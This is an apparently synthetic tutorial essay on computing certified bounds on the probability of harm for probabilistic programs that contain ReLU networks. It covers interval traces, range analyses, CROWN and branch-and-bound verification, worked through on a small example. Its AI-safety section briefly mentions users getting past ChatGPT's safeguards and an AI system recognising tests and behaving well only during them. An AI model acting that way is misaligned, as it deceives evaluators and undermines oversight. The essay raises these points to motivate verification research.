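# Certified probability bounds for generative programs that contain neural networks

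## Background: bounding the probability of harm when a program contains a neural network

A generative program, often called a probabilistic program in the literature, describes an uncertain situation by simulating it. Besides the arithmetic and if-statements of any other program, it has one instruction that draws a random value from a distribution and another that weights the current run by how well it fits an observation. People write such programs to find out how probable an outcome is. When the outcome is harmful, such as a collision, they may want a certified bound, which is a number that the true probability certainly does not exceed, rather than an estimate. A certified bound is harder to obtain when one step of the program is a neural network, because the proof has to cover the network's behaviour on every input the program could feed to it, along with the draws and branches around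 it.

### Drawing, branching and conditioning

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses the example of a lost pedestrian. The program draws the pedestrian's starting distance from home uniformly between 0 and 3 km. Until the pedestrian is home, it repeatedly draws a step length of up to 1 km and tosses a fair coin for the direction. After the walk, a step counter shows a total of 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the pedestrian probably started.

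Suppose that the random numbers in one run, each between 0 and 1, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. These numbers are the trace of the run. The first puts the start at 0.3 km. The second gives a step of 0.2 km, which leads away from home because the third is below one half. The fourth gives a step of 0.7 km, which leads towards home because the fifth is above one half, and takes the pedestrian past the door. The total distance walked is 0.9 km. The program uses the counter reading in a conditioning statement (usually written "observe" or "score"), which multiplies the weight of the run by a likelihood. Here the likelihood is the normal density at a distance of two standard deviations, about 0.54. A run with a total of exactly 1.1 km would get a weight of about 3.99, roughly seven times as much.

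The probability of an outcome is the total weight of the traces that lead to it, divided by the total weight of all traces. Both totals are integrals when the draws are continuous. In a program without conditioning statements, every weight is 1, so the quotient is the ordinary probability of the outcome.

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) explains conditioning on discrete quantities as running the program many times and discarding every run that contradicts the observation. For example, suppose two dice are observed to sum to 8. One can roll both dice and discard the runs with any other sum. Alternatively, one can roll only the first die and multiply the run's weight by the probability that the second die makes up the difference, which is 1/6 if the first shows 2 to 6 and zero if it shows 1. Under both procedures, the first die has a probability of 1/5 for each value from 2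 to 6.

When an observation is continuous, discarding the runs that do not match it would leave none, because any exact value has probability zero. Widely used languages such as Stan and Pyro therefore use a density in place of the probability, as the pedestrian program does. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows where this substitution fails. If X is drawn from the standard normal distribution and X² is observed to equal 4, then by symmetry X is 2 or −2, with probability one half each. The usual method, which uses masses for discrete variables and densities for continuous ones, gives each of the two values a "probability" of 2. Some systems silently give every run a weight of zero, and others force the user to add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model. Saad finds similar problems when a conditioning statement is inside a branch that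 only some runs take. A certified bound can therefore correctly enclose the program's quotient even when that quotient has no sensible statistical meaning.

### What the network does, and the example

A neural network in a generative program is a deterministic function, so the randomness comes from the draws around it. A learned model of a vehicle's motion takes the current position and speed and returns the next ones, which the program feeds back in at the following time step. A classifier's label may determine which branch runs, such as whether a car brakes. A network can also supply the probabilities for a draw. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a sequence model's output probabilities as the step probabilities of a Markov chain, a model of random moves between states. A network can supply the likelihood in a conditioning statement too,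 and then loose bounds on its output also loosen the bounds on the weights of the runs.

Much of the work on bounds concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network is therefore an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) over any set of inputs on which no unit switches between on (z > 0) and off. Most of the difficulty in computing bounds comes from the boundaries between these sets, where the function's slope can change.

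One small program will serve as the example throughout:

```
x1 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
x2 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
y  = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
harmful if y > 1
```

The third line is the network, which adds the outputs of two ReLU units. If x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0.3, the units return 1.1 and 0.5, so y is 1.6 and the run is harmful. If x1 is 0.2 and x2 is 0.5, they return 0.7 and 0, and the run is safe. Since both draws are uniform, the probability of harm is the fraction of the input square's area that is harmful. The harmful part has an area of 5/4 and the whole square has an area of 4, so the exact probability is 5/16, or 0.3125. For larger networks the exact value isn't known in advance, but here we can use it to check every method.

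### Sound bounds and tight bounds

A sound bound is guaranteed to contain the true value, with no chance of sampling error. A tight bound has lower and upper ends that are close together. A bound can have either property without the other. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 is a sound bound on any probability but gives no information, and a narrow interval that misses the true value is tight but not sound.

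A first sound bound on the example needs only hand calculation. On the half of the square where x1 is zero or less, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both be positive, and neither can exceed 1, so y is at most 1 and the run is safe. On the quarter where x1 is greater than 1/2, the run is harmful. ReLU never returns less than its input, so y is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is more than 1. The remaining strip, with x1 from 0 to 1/2, is undecided. The probability of harm is therefore at least 0.25 and at most 0.5. The gap of 0.25 is the undecided mass, the probability of the inputs that the analysis has proved neither harmful nor safe. Cutting the strip into smaller pieces and repeating the analysis on each would shrink the gap.

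*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) automates this kind of bookkeeping for a network with random inputs and no surrounding program. The algorithm divides the input space into safe, unsafe and unknown pieces. The total probability of the safe pieces is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces is an upper bound. Subdivision continues until the total probability of the unknown pieces falls below a user-chosen threshold, and the paper includes a proof that the algorithm terminates. Researchers call a method "complete" if, given enough time, it can close the gap between the bounds or make it as small as anyone asks. *BaB-prob* (2025) includes a proof that its method, also for a network alone, is sound and complete.

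Sampling gives only an estimate. A thousand runs of the example would typically produce an estimate within about 0.015 of the truth, and a 95% confidence interval around it would miss the truth in about one repetition out of twenty. That is good enough for most purposes in the example, but much less good for rare harms. If the true probability is one in a million, a thousand runs will almost certainly show no harm. Users of more elaborate samplers also cannot always tell whether the samplers have converged. When Beutner and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on the pedestrian program, importance sampling in the language Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro, the results disagreed. They also computed bounds by running the program on intervals of values instead of single values. These bounds were tight enough to show that the Pyro result was wrong, because it fell outside them. The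 Anglican result lay inside.

Beutner and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, interval runs can bring the lower and upper bounds as close together as desired, but they also report that their tool performs poorly on programs with many random draws. The number of boxes, and with it the computing time, grows exponentially with the number of draws. With ten slices per draw, the two draws in the example give 100 boxes, and a program with twenty draws gives 10²⁰, before any branching.

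### The demand from AI safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI systems should have to show quantitative guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their scheme has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In the example, the two draws serve as a very small world model, the network is the AI system, "y is at most 1" is the specification, and whatever method bounds the probability of harm is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest generative programs as one form of world model, because such programs can combine randomness, readable code and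 learned components. They also suggest that language models could write the programs for people to audit.

The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc tests are near the bottom, and sampling that would converge if it ran forever is at level 6. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The paper calls for level 8 or higher. It argues that testers may fail to find the dangerous case, and notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* adds that tests are spot checks, that conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

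The question of whether anyone can compute useful bounds for such systems predates the 2024 paper. *A list of core AI safety problems*, a forum post by David Dalrymple that had appeared by August 2023, proposed ruling out bad behaviour in untested situations with "guaranteed probabilistic bounds via stochastic model checking". Stochastic model checking algorithms compute the probability of reaching a bad state in a model with random transitions. A commenter doubted that Dalrymple's proposal was feasible even in principle. The methods the commenter had in mind query the network to build a Markov chain and then analyse the chain, and a realistic world model has far too many states and actions for that. Merging states would save time, but the result would then depend on the quality of the merging.

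Dalrymple, who posts as davidad and whose profile lists him as programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, replied. He agreed that computing time trades off against tightness but disagreed that soundness was at risk, saying that a method can produce a sound bound on a model with uncountably many states in finite time. He referred the commenter to abstractions that replace the continuous states with finitely many cells and give each move between cells a probability interval instead of a single number. If the bound turned out too loose to justify confidence in the AI system, under his plan the system would never leave its isolated environment, and "the failure is a flop rather than a foom" (foom being slang for a runaway AI). He also did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and said that powerful AI heuristics would have to help search for proofs.

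Dalrymple is clearly right about soundness, since even the interval from 0 to 1 is sound. The plan therefore depends entirely on tightness, which he concedes the bounds may lack. His reassurance about failure also assumes that people will keep a promising system contained when the only reason not to release it is a disappointing bound.

### Bounds are relative to the program

A certified bound is a theorem about a program, and a program that describes a situation is a model of it. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) describe a model as a stand-in for the system one wants to understand, as a laboratory mouse stands in for a human patient. If the model is wrong, the theorem remains true, but the real probability may lie outside the bound. Suppose a flawless analysis of the example shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.32, but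 in reality x1 ranges uniformly from −1 to 1.2. The real probability of harm is then 0.375. Refining the analysis would not reveal the error, because it is in the first line of the program.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. They also want the model to include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, then one should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 0.90 over a hundred steps and about 0.37 over a thousand, so small doubts about the model can greatly weaken an excellent bound.

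One proposal for parts of the world that nobody can model precisely, especially human behaviour, is to have the model specify a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to cover all of them. In the example, the model might allow any upper limit for x1 between 0.9 and 1.2. The probability of harm then ranges from about 0.28 to 0.375, and a sound bound has to contain the whole range. Covering more possible worlds makes the bound safer to rely on but looser, and here the extra looseness does not come from the network.

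Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start instead from a set of candidate theories of the world, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. To bound the probability of harm from an action, they multiply each theory's plausibility given the data by the probability of harm under that theory. The bound is the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. For example, if one theory has plausibility 0.9 and harm probability 0.01, and another has plausibility 0.1 and harm probability 0.5, the products are 0.009 and 0.05. The bound is therefore 0.5, although the plausibility-weighted average is only about 0.06. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among the open problems. The bounds are also not sound in the sense defined above, because Bengio and colleagues state that they hold only with some probability and that raising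 it generally loosens them. The procedure still depends on the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates and has some prior weight.

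## Bounds for a whole program: running it on intervals

The interval runs that exposed Pyro's error on the pedestrian program work for programs in general. An interval run gives each draw a range instead of a single number and carries the ranges through the arithmetic, so it covers every ordinary run whose draws lie in those ranges. GuBPI ("Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference"), a tool built by Beutner and colleagues, adds up such runs to get a lower and an upper bound.

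### Interval traces

An interval trace is a list of intervals between 0 and 1, one for each draw. This range is enough because a program can turn a uniform draw from it into a draw from any other distribution on the real line. In the pedestrian program, the first interval of the trace [0.1, 0.2], [0.9, 1], [0.6, 1] puts the start between 0.3 and 0.6 km from home, and the second gives a step of 0.9 to 1 km. The third lies above one half, so the step leads towards home whatever the exact draw was. The pedestrian's position after the step is between 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which is certainly past the door. The total distance is 0.9 to 1 km, so the normal density of the counter reading lies between 0.54 and 2.42.

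The volume of an interval trace is the product of the interval widths, here 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. It is the probability that the draws land in those intervals. Suppose the question is whether the pedestrian started within 1 km of home. All the runs under this trace did, and together they add at least 0.004 × 0.54, or about 0.0022, and at most 0.004 × 2.42, or about 0.0097, to the weight of that outcome. For a set U of results, the two bounds are sums over many interval traces t:

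```
lower(U) = sum of volume(t) × smallest weight(t),
           over the t whose result interval lies inside U
upper(U) = sum of volume(t) × largest weight(t),
           over the t whose result interval overlaps U
```

For the lower bound, the traces must not overlap, or the sum would count some runs twice. For the upper bound, they must cover all possible draws, except perhaps a set of probability zero. With a single draw, the intervals [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1] work for an upper bound but not for a lower one. A loop that ends when a draw falls below one half needs infinitely many traces. The first has one draw below one half, the second has a draw above one half followed by one below, and so on. These traces leave out only the runs in which no draw falls below one half, which together have probability zero.

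When an interval straddles the condition of an if-statement, GuBPI follows both branches and sets the smallest weight on each to zero, because neither branch is certain to run. This keeps the bounds sound but loosens them. Beutner and colleagues give the example of a program that weights a run by 50 on one branch and 100 on the other. The total must lie between 50 and 100, but the rule gives bounds of 0 and 150.

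The two-draw example has no weights, so each box counts with its share of the square's area. Cutting each draw into equal slices and calculating by hand gives these bounds on the probability of harm, whose true value is 0.3125. (A box whose interval for y merely touches 1 can count on either side, since y equals exactly 1 with probability zero.)

| Slices per draw | Boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
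|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.275 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.305 | 0.32 |

Going from 100 boxes to 400 helps little. Consider the box in which x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.5 to 0.7 for x1 + x2 and 0.4 to 0.6 for x1 − x2, so it bounds y between 0.9 and 1.3 and leaves the box undecided. But y equals 2·x1 everywhere in this box, so it lies between 1 and 1.2, and the box is harmful. The upper bound is too high because it adds the largest x1 + x2, which needs x2 = 0.1, to the largest x1 − x2, which needs x2 = 0. This kind of error is called lost correlation. Of the 30 boxes still undecided with 20 slices, only 10 contain both harmful and safe points. The other 20 are undecided because of lost correlation.

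### Soundness and completeness

The soundness theorem has very few conditions. If the interval traces do not overlap, the lower bound never exceeds the true total weight of the outcome, and if they cover all possible draws, the upper bound is never below it. The proof uses the fact that if an interval trace contains the draws of an ordinary run, its result and weight intervals contain that run's result and weight.

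The completeness theorem concerns tightness. For every ε > 0 there is a countable set of interval traces whose upper bound is at most ε above the truth and whose lower bound is at most ε below it. It has three conditions:

- The program stops with probability 1.
- Each drawn value occurs at most once in any one if-condition, at most once in any one weight and at most once in the returned result.
- The program's basic operations are continuous on each of countably many boxes that make up their domain, and the inputs that an operation sends into a given interval can be filled up with boxes, apart from a set of probability zero.

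A program that draws s and branches on whether s − s is at most zero shows why the second condition is needed. The difference is always exactly zero, but if s lies in [0.4, 0.5], interval arithmetic puts s − s in [−0.1, 0.1]. Splitting the interval more finely narrows this range, but it always includes positive numbers, so the branch stays undecided. Beutner and colleagues found that most examples in the literature meet the condition. A neural network normally violates it, because each input reaches the output through many units. In the two-unit example, both x1 and x2 occur twice in y.

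The condition is sufficient but not necessary for tight bounds, and the bounds in the table do converge to 0.3125. On a box with sides of length h, the interval for y extends beyond the true range by an amount proportional to h. The undecided boxes all lie close to the line y = 1, and their total area shrinks with h. The s − s program fails because every run lands exactly on the threshold. The same reasoning applies to any ReLU network whose output equals the threshold with probability zero, although it may require far too many boxes to compute.

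The theorem also allows infinitely many traces. Finitely many are enough to bring the lower bound as close as desired to the true value, but the upper bound sometimes needs infinitely many. If a program's weights have no upper limit, then any finite collection of traces includes at least one whose weights have no upper limit, which makes the upper bound infinite.

### Paths and polytopes

Before slicing the draws, GuBPI runs the program symbolically, with a variable in place of each draw. At every if-statement it explores both branches and records the condition for each. It also records every weight as a formula. This produces a list of paths, each with its conditions on the draws. The total weight of an outcome is a sum of integrals, one per path, each taken over the draws that satisfy that path's conditions.

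When the conditions are linear, those draws form a polytope, a region with flat sides. If the weights are linear too, existing software can exactly integrate the resulting polynomial over the polytope, but Beutner and colleagues found that this software did not scale to interesting programs. GuBPI therefore slices the range of each linear weight formula and computes the volume of the matching piece of the polytope for each slice. In the pedestrian example, it slices the total distance walked instead of each step, which takes far fewer pieces. The normal density is not linear, but GuBPI can bound it from the interval for the distance. If an if-condition is itself non-linear, GuBPI goes back to slicing the draws.

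On the two-unit example, this version would give the exact answer without slicing. Written as an if-statement, each ReLU has an "on" branch and an "off" branch, which makes four paths. With both units on, y is 2·x1, and the harmful polygon has probability 3/16. On each of the two paths with only one unit on, the harmful region is a triangle of probability 1/16. With both off, y is zero, so that path adds nothing, and the total is 5/16. However, a network of 30 ReLU units could have up to 2³⁰ paths, about a billion. Treating ReLU as a basic operation on intervals keeps a single path but loses the correlation again.

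### Loops that may run forever

The pedestrian may take any number of steps, so the program has infinitely many paths. Cutting a loop off at a fixed depth and ignoring the remaining paths can give a wrong answer. Beutner and colleagues found benchmarks that did this in the repository of PSI, an exact solver, and the cut changed the results. In one benchmark, it produced a spike at 10, the depth of the cut.

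For programs without conditioning, the unexplored paths are easy to account for. If the explored paths have probability at least 1 − c, and the outcome has probability at most b on them, it has probability at most b + c overall. This bound fails with conditioning, because a few unexplored runs might have very large weights. GuBPI covers the unexplored part with interval types. Past a chosen depth, it replaces the rest of the recursion with two intervals, one for the value it returns and one for the weight it contributes. For the pedestrian, the rest of the walk returns a distance between 0 and infinity and multiplies the weight by exactly 1. These intervals are crude but often good enough. If the pedestrian has already walked 1.6 km when the tool cuts the path off, the final total must be at least 1.6 km, so the density of the 1.1 km reading is at most 0.000015.

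GuBPI finds these intervals by enlarging a guess until it is consistent with the program. When an end of the interval moves, GuBPI pushes it straight to infinity, because otherwise the guesses might grow from [0, 1] to [0, 2] to [0, 3] without end. This standard technique is called widening. The resulting interval doesn't show how probability is distributed inside it. For a random walk that can drift either way, the best available interval is the whole number line.

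Programs whose variables are all whole numbers allow more precise treatment. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) starts with a puzzle about the expected number of throws when someone throws a die until it shows a 6 and every throw is even. On each pass through the loop, 1/6 of the weight leaves with a 6, 1/3 stays in the loop with a 2 or a 4, and the remaining half is discarded because the throw is odd. After ten passes, the weight still in the loop is (1/3)¹⁰, less than two parts in 100,000. Adding this remaining weight to the weight found so far for any outcome gives a sound upper bound on that outcome's weight.

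The leftover might belong to runs of any length, so this method cannot bound the expected number of throws. The second method of Zaiser and colleagues can. It searches for a distribution that is an upper bound on the weight in the loop and that shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each further pass, which requires solving polynomial inequalities. If the search succeeds, a geometric series bounds the total weight of all remaining passes, and also the average number of throws. In the puzzle the true average is 1.5, not the 3 that a three-sided die would give. Some programs have no such distribution, and solving the inequalities doesn't scale to very large programs. The method's programming language also lacks continuous draws and direct multiplication, so the method can't handle a network that takes random real numbers as inputs.

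### How tight the bounds are in practice

Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI on 18 benchmarks with a 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani for programs without conditioning. Each benchmark is a small program with a question about its outcome. The table shows five of the results.

| Benchmark question | 2013 tool | GuBPI | GuBPI's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| tug-of-war, first | [0.6126, 0.6227] | [0.6134, 0.6135] | 0.72 s |
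| herman-3 | [0.3750, 0.4091] | [0.3749, 0.3751] | 124 s |
| ex-fig6, first | [0.1619, 0.7956] | [0.1899, 0.1903] | 21.2 s |
| ex-fig6, fourth | [0.4400, 3.0956] | [0.8682, 0.9666] | 27.4 s |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, first | [0.5515, 0.5632] | [0.0003, 0.0004] | 0.86 s |

Most of GuBPI's intervals are very narrow, although the tool is usually slower. The four ex-fig6 questions are about the probability that a counter ends at no more than 1, 2, 5 and 8, and the width of GuBPI's interval grows from 0.0004 on the first to almost 0.1 on the fourth. That is still far better than the 2013 tool's result, an upper bound of 3.0956, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

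The last row is more worrying, because both tools' bounds are supposed to be guaranteed but the intervals don't overlap. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI, so the older result is probably wrong. A soundness theorem for a method doesn't rule out mistakes in the code that implements it or in how someone encodes the question.

GuBPI scales poorly to larger programs. The 2013 paper also proposed benchmarks, outside these 18, with so many if-statements that GuBPI could not handle them, a problem known as path explosion. One of these programs has no loops or recursion, so its paths are finite in number, but GuBPI could not even list them in reasonable time. The 2013 tool handles these programs better because it examines only a sample of the paths. GuBPI also slows down as the number of random draws grows. On a model that mixes two normal distributions, it took 39 seconds in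 one dimension and four hours in two. The pedestrian program took 84 minutes, partly because its expected running time is infinite.

Beutner and colleagues also tried simulation-based calibration, a statistical check that draws parameters, generates data from them and tests whether the sampler recovers the parameters in the right proportions. On the pedestrian example it ran for 32 hours without a clear result, and they estimated that a conclusive run would take more than 300. On the two-dimensional mixture it took only an hour and a half, and on mixtures of higher dimension it clearly outperformed GuBPI. The interval method therefore works best on small programs with awkward control flow.

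None of the benchmarks that Beutner and colleagues name or describe contains a neural network. They are mostly random walks, coin and alarm puzzles, counting loops and small statistical models. The theory allows networks, since they consist of sums, products and a simple non-linear function, all of which have interval versions. But networks combine the features that hurt GuBPI most. They often have many inputs, use each input many times and, if written out as if-statements, have a huge number of paths. GuBPI's good results on tug-of-war are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a learned model of a car.

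### Reusing any range analysis

Kirkeby (2020), in *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs*, shows that any sound range analysis can be used in place of interval arithmetic, even one not designed with probability in mind. The program makes no random draws itself but takes random inputs. One divides the inputs into finitely many pieces of known probability and uses the analysis to compute, for each piece, a set that contains every output from that piece. The upper bound on an outcome's probability is the total probability of the pieces whose set overlaps the outcome, and the lower bound is the total probability of the pieces whose set lies entirely inside it. These are the sums from the interval traces with every weight equal to 1, except that the analysis is now a black box.

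Combining two analyses can give tighter bounds than either gives alone. Kirkeby takes a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to x and runs forever if x is negative. The input is negative with probability 1/3, zero with probability 1/4 and positive with probability 5/12. An analysis that tracks only signs cannot rule out that the program runs forever, so it bounds the probability of the output 0 between 0 and 2/3. An analysis that only checks whether the program stops gives bounds of 0 and 1. Intersecting the two output sets for each piece of the input, before adding up the probabilities, shows that the zero input can only produce 0. This raises the lower bound to 1/4, the true value, whereas taking the better of the two final bounds would leave it at 0.

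Treating the program as a black box can also avoid some double counting. When an if-condition is undecided, David Monniaux's earlier probabilistic analysis splits the piece in two and gives each half the piece's full probability. If both halves reach the outcome, the analysis counts that probability twice. On a small program with one branch, it gave an upper bound of 1, while Kirkeby's sum gave 5/6.

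Rare outcomes are still hard to bound tightly. Another of Kirkeby's programs adds four independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that the total lies between −4 and −3. With ten slices per input there are 10,000 boxes, of which 70 can give a total in that range, including 5 that always do. The bounds are therefore 0.0005 and 0.007, and the true probability is about 0.0026. The bounds differ by less than 0.01, but the upper one is 14 times the lower one, and that ratio matters for estimating how often a rare harm happens.

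A program with a fixed number of draws and no conditioning statements fits Kirkeby's setting once the draws become inputs. If the program has conditioning statements, the analysis must bound each run's weight as well as its result. The network in a program can have its own analysis. In the two-unit example with 20 slices per draw, an analysis that returned the exact range of y on each box would give bounds of 0.30 and 0.325, where interval arithmetic gave 0.275 and 0.35. The remaining gap comes from the 10 boxes that the line y = 1 crosses, and it can be closed only by using smaller boxes or computing the exact area of the harmful part of each crossed box.

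## Bounds on a network's outputs over a box of inputs

To use Kirkeby's sums on a program with a neural network, we need, for each box of draws, an interval that contains every output the network can produce from draws in that box.

In the example, the box where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5 holds 1/16 of the total probability. Both units are on throughout the box, so y equals 2·x1 and every run is harmful except those on the edge x1 = 0.5, which have probability zero. An analysis that fails to find this adds 1/16 to the undecided mass.

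### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer, first for the weighted sum z and then for the ReLU output. z is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. It is largest when these ends are swapped.

```
z = w1·h1 + ... + wn·hn + b,   with each hi in [li, ui]

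lower(z) = b + sum of wi·li over positive wi + sum of wi·ui over negative wi
upper(z) = b + sum of wi·ui over positive wi + sum of wi·li over negative wi

ReLU(z) lies between max(0, lower(z)) and max(0, upper(z))
```

The last line holds because ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the ends of the interval for z gives the ends of the interval for the output. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

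On the example box, x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x1 − x2 between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged. Adding them gives 0.5 to 2.5 for y, but the true range is 1 to 2. The interval for each unit is exact, so the error comes entirely from the last addition, which ignores the correlation between the two units.

The error grows with depth, because each layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network with two hidden layers, where p lies between −2 and 2 and q between −1 and 3:

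```
h1 = ReLU(2·p + q)          h2 = ReLU(−3·p + 4·q)
g1 = ReLU(4·h1 − 2·h2)      g2 = ReLU(2·h1 + h2)
output = −2·g1 + g2
```

Interval propagation puts the output between −56 and 32. The exact range is −33 to 18.9.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs by bounding the output with linear functions of them. The best-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. A unit that is on for the whole box simply outputs z, and a unit that is off outputs 0, so neither needs an approximation. If z can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u as the ends of its interval, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

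```
a·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l) / (u − l),    for any slope a from 0 to 1
```

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, which are 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin. It lies at or below zero for negative z and at or below z for positive z, so it never exceeds the ReLU.

On the example box, neither unit needs these lines. The method writes y as (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which simplifies to 2·x1. It then inserts the ends of the box and gets the exact range of 1 to 2, which shows that the box is harmful.

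For deeper networks, the method works backwards from the output by repeated substitution. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, because a negative weight reverses the inequality. It then writes each ReLU's input z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The lower bound is the minimum of the resulting linear function over the box, which occurs at a corner determined by the signs of the coefficients.

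In the two-layer network, the sum inside g1 lies between −36 and 28 by interval propagation, and g2 is never off. Since g1 has the weight −2, its upper line, 0.4375·(4·h1 − 2·h2) + 15.75, goes into the lower bound. Collecting terms gives

```
output ≥ −1.5·h1 + 2.75·h2 − 31.5
       ≥ −1.75·p − 0.875·q − 35.875
       ≥ −42
```

The second line uses the upper line for h1 and a lower line with slope 0 for h2. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3. Both bounds are much closer to the exact range than the interval bounds are.

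The slope of each lower line can be any value between 0 and 1. In the bound above, slope 0 for h2 gives −42, slope 1 gives −66, and a slope of about 0.08 gives −40.7. The method α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

The same search can narrow the ranges of the hidden units. In the two-layer network, a better slope lowers the upper bound on the sum inside g1 from 28 to 24.5. This tightens the upper line for g1, and choosing the slope for h2 again then raises the lower bound to −36.75. Optimising the slopes thus closes more than half of the gap between −42 and the true minimum of −33.

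### Splitting on neurons

Better slopes cannot remove all the error. In the running example, the network's output never exceeds 1 on the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 0.5, so the box is safe. The unit's input, x1 − x2, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its upper line is 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.25. Adding x1 + x2 gives an upper bound of 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25, which reaches 1.25 at x1 = x2 = 0.5. The upper line has no free slope to adjust, so the box stays undecided.

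Splitting on the unit proves that y is at most 1, because y equals 2·x1 when x1 − x2 is zero or more and x1 + x2 when it is zero or less, and neither exceeds 1 on the box. Branch and bound repeats this step. It splits on one undecided unit, bounds both halves, discards any half where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. When a piece has no undecided units left, the network is affine on it, and linear programming finds the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, meaning that in exact arithmetic it always ends with a proof or an input that violates the property. Tools can also split the box itself, which works best when there are few inputs.

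A split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bounds. Suppose x1 lies between 0 and 0.8 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, and the split gives the half where x1 − x2 is at most zero. On this half y equals x1 + x2, which can reach 1.2 over the whole box. Since x2 − x1 is at least zero on this half, adding β·(x2 − x1) to the upper bound keeps it valid for any β of zero or more. With β = 1 the bound becomes 2·x2, which is at most 0.8. β-CROWN searches for good values of β by gradient steps, as for the slopes. Earlier complete tools solved a linear program for every piece, and Marzari and colleagues report that the newer approach is much faster because it runs on graphics processors.

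Another successor, GCP-CROWN, adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that rule out combinations of neuron values that the separate bounds on each neuron allow. GenBaB, also a successor, extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU, including those in transformers.

The number of pieces can double with each undecided unit, as the number of paths can in GuBPI. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that always did this quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems with no known fast algorithm.

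One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three terms, such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network with one hidden layer can encode this problem, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One network output starts at 1 and subtracts all the clause units, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. A second output excludes fractional values by adding up each variable's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which takes two more units per variable. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. Edoardo Manino turned this idea into a test for verification tools, with up to 100 variables per problem.

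### What current tools can settle

Teams compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. A tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

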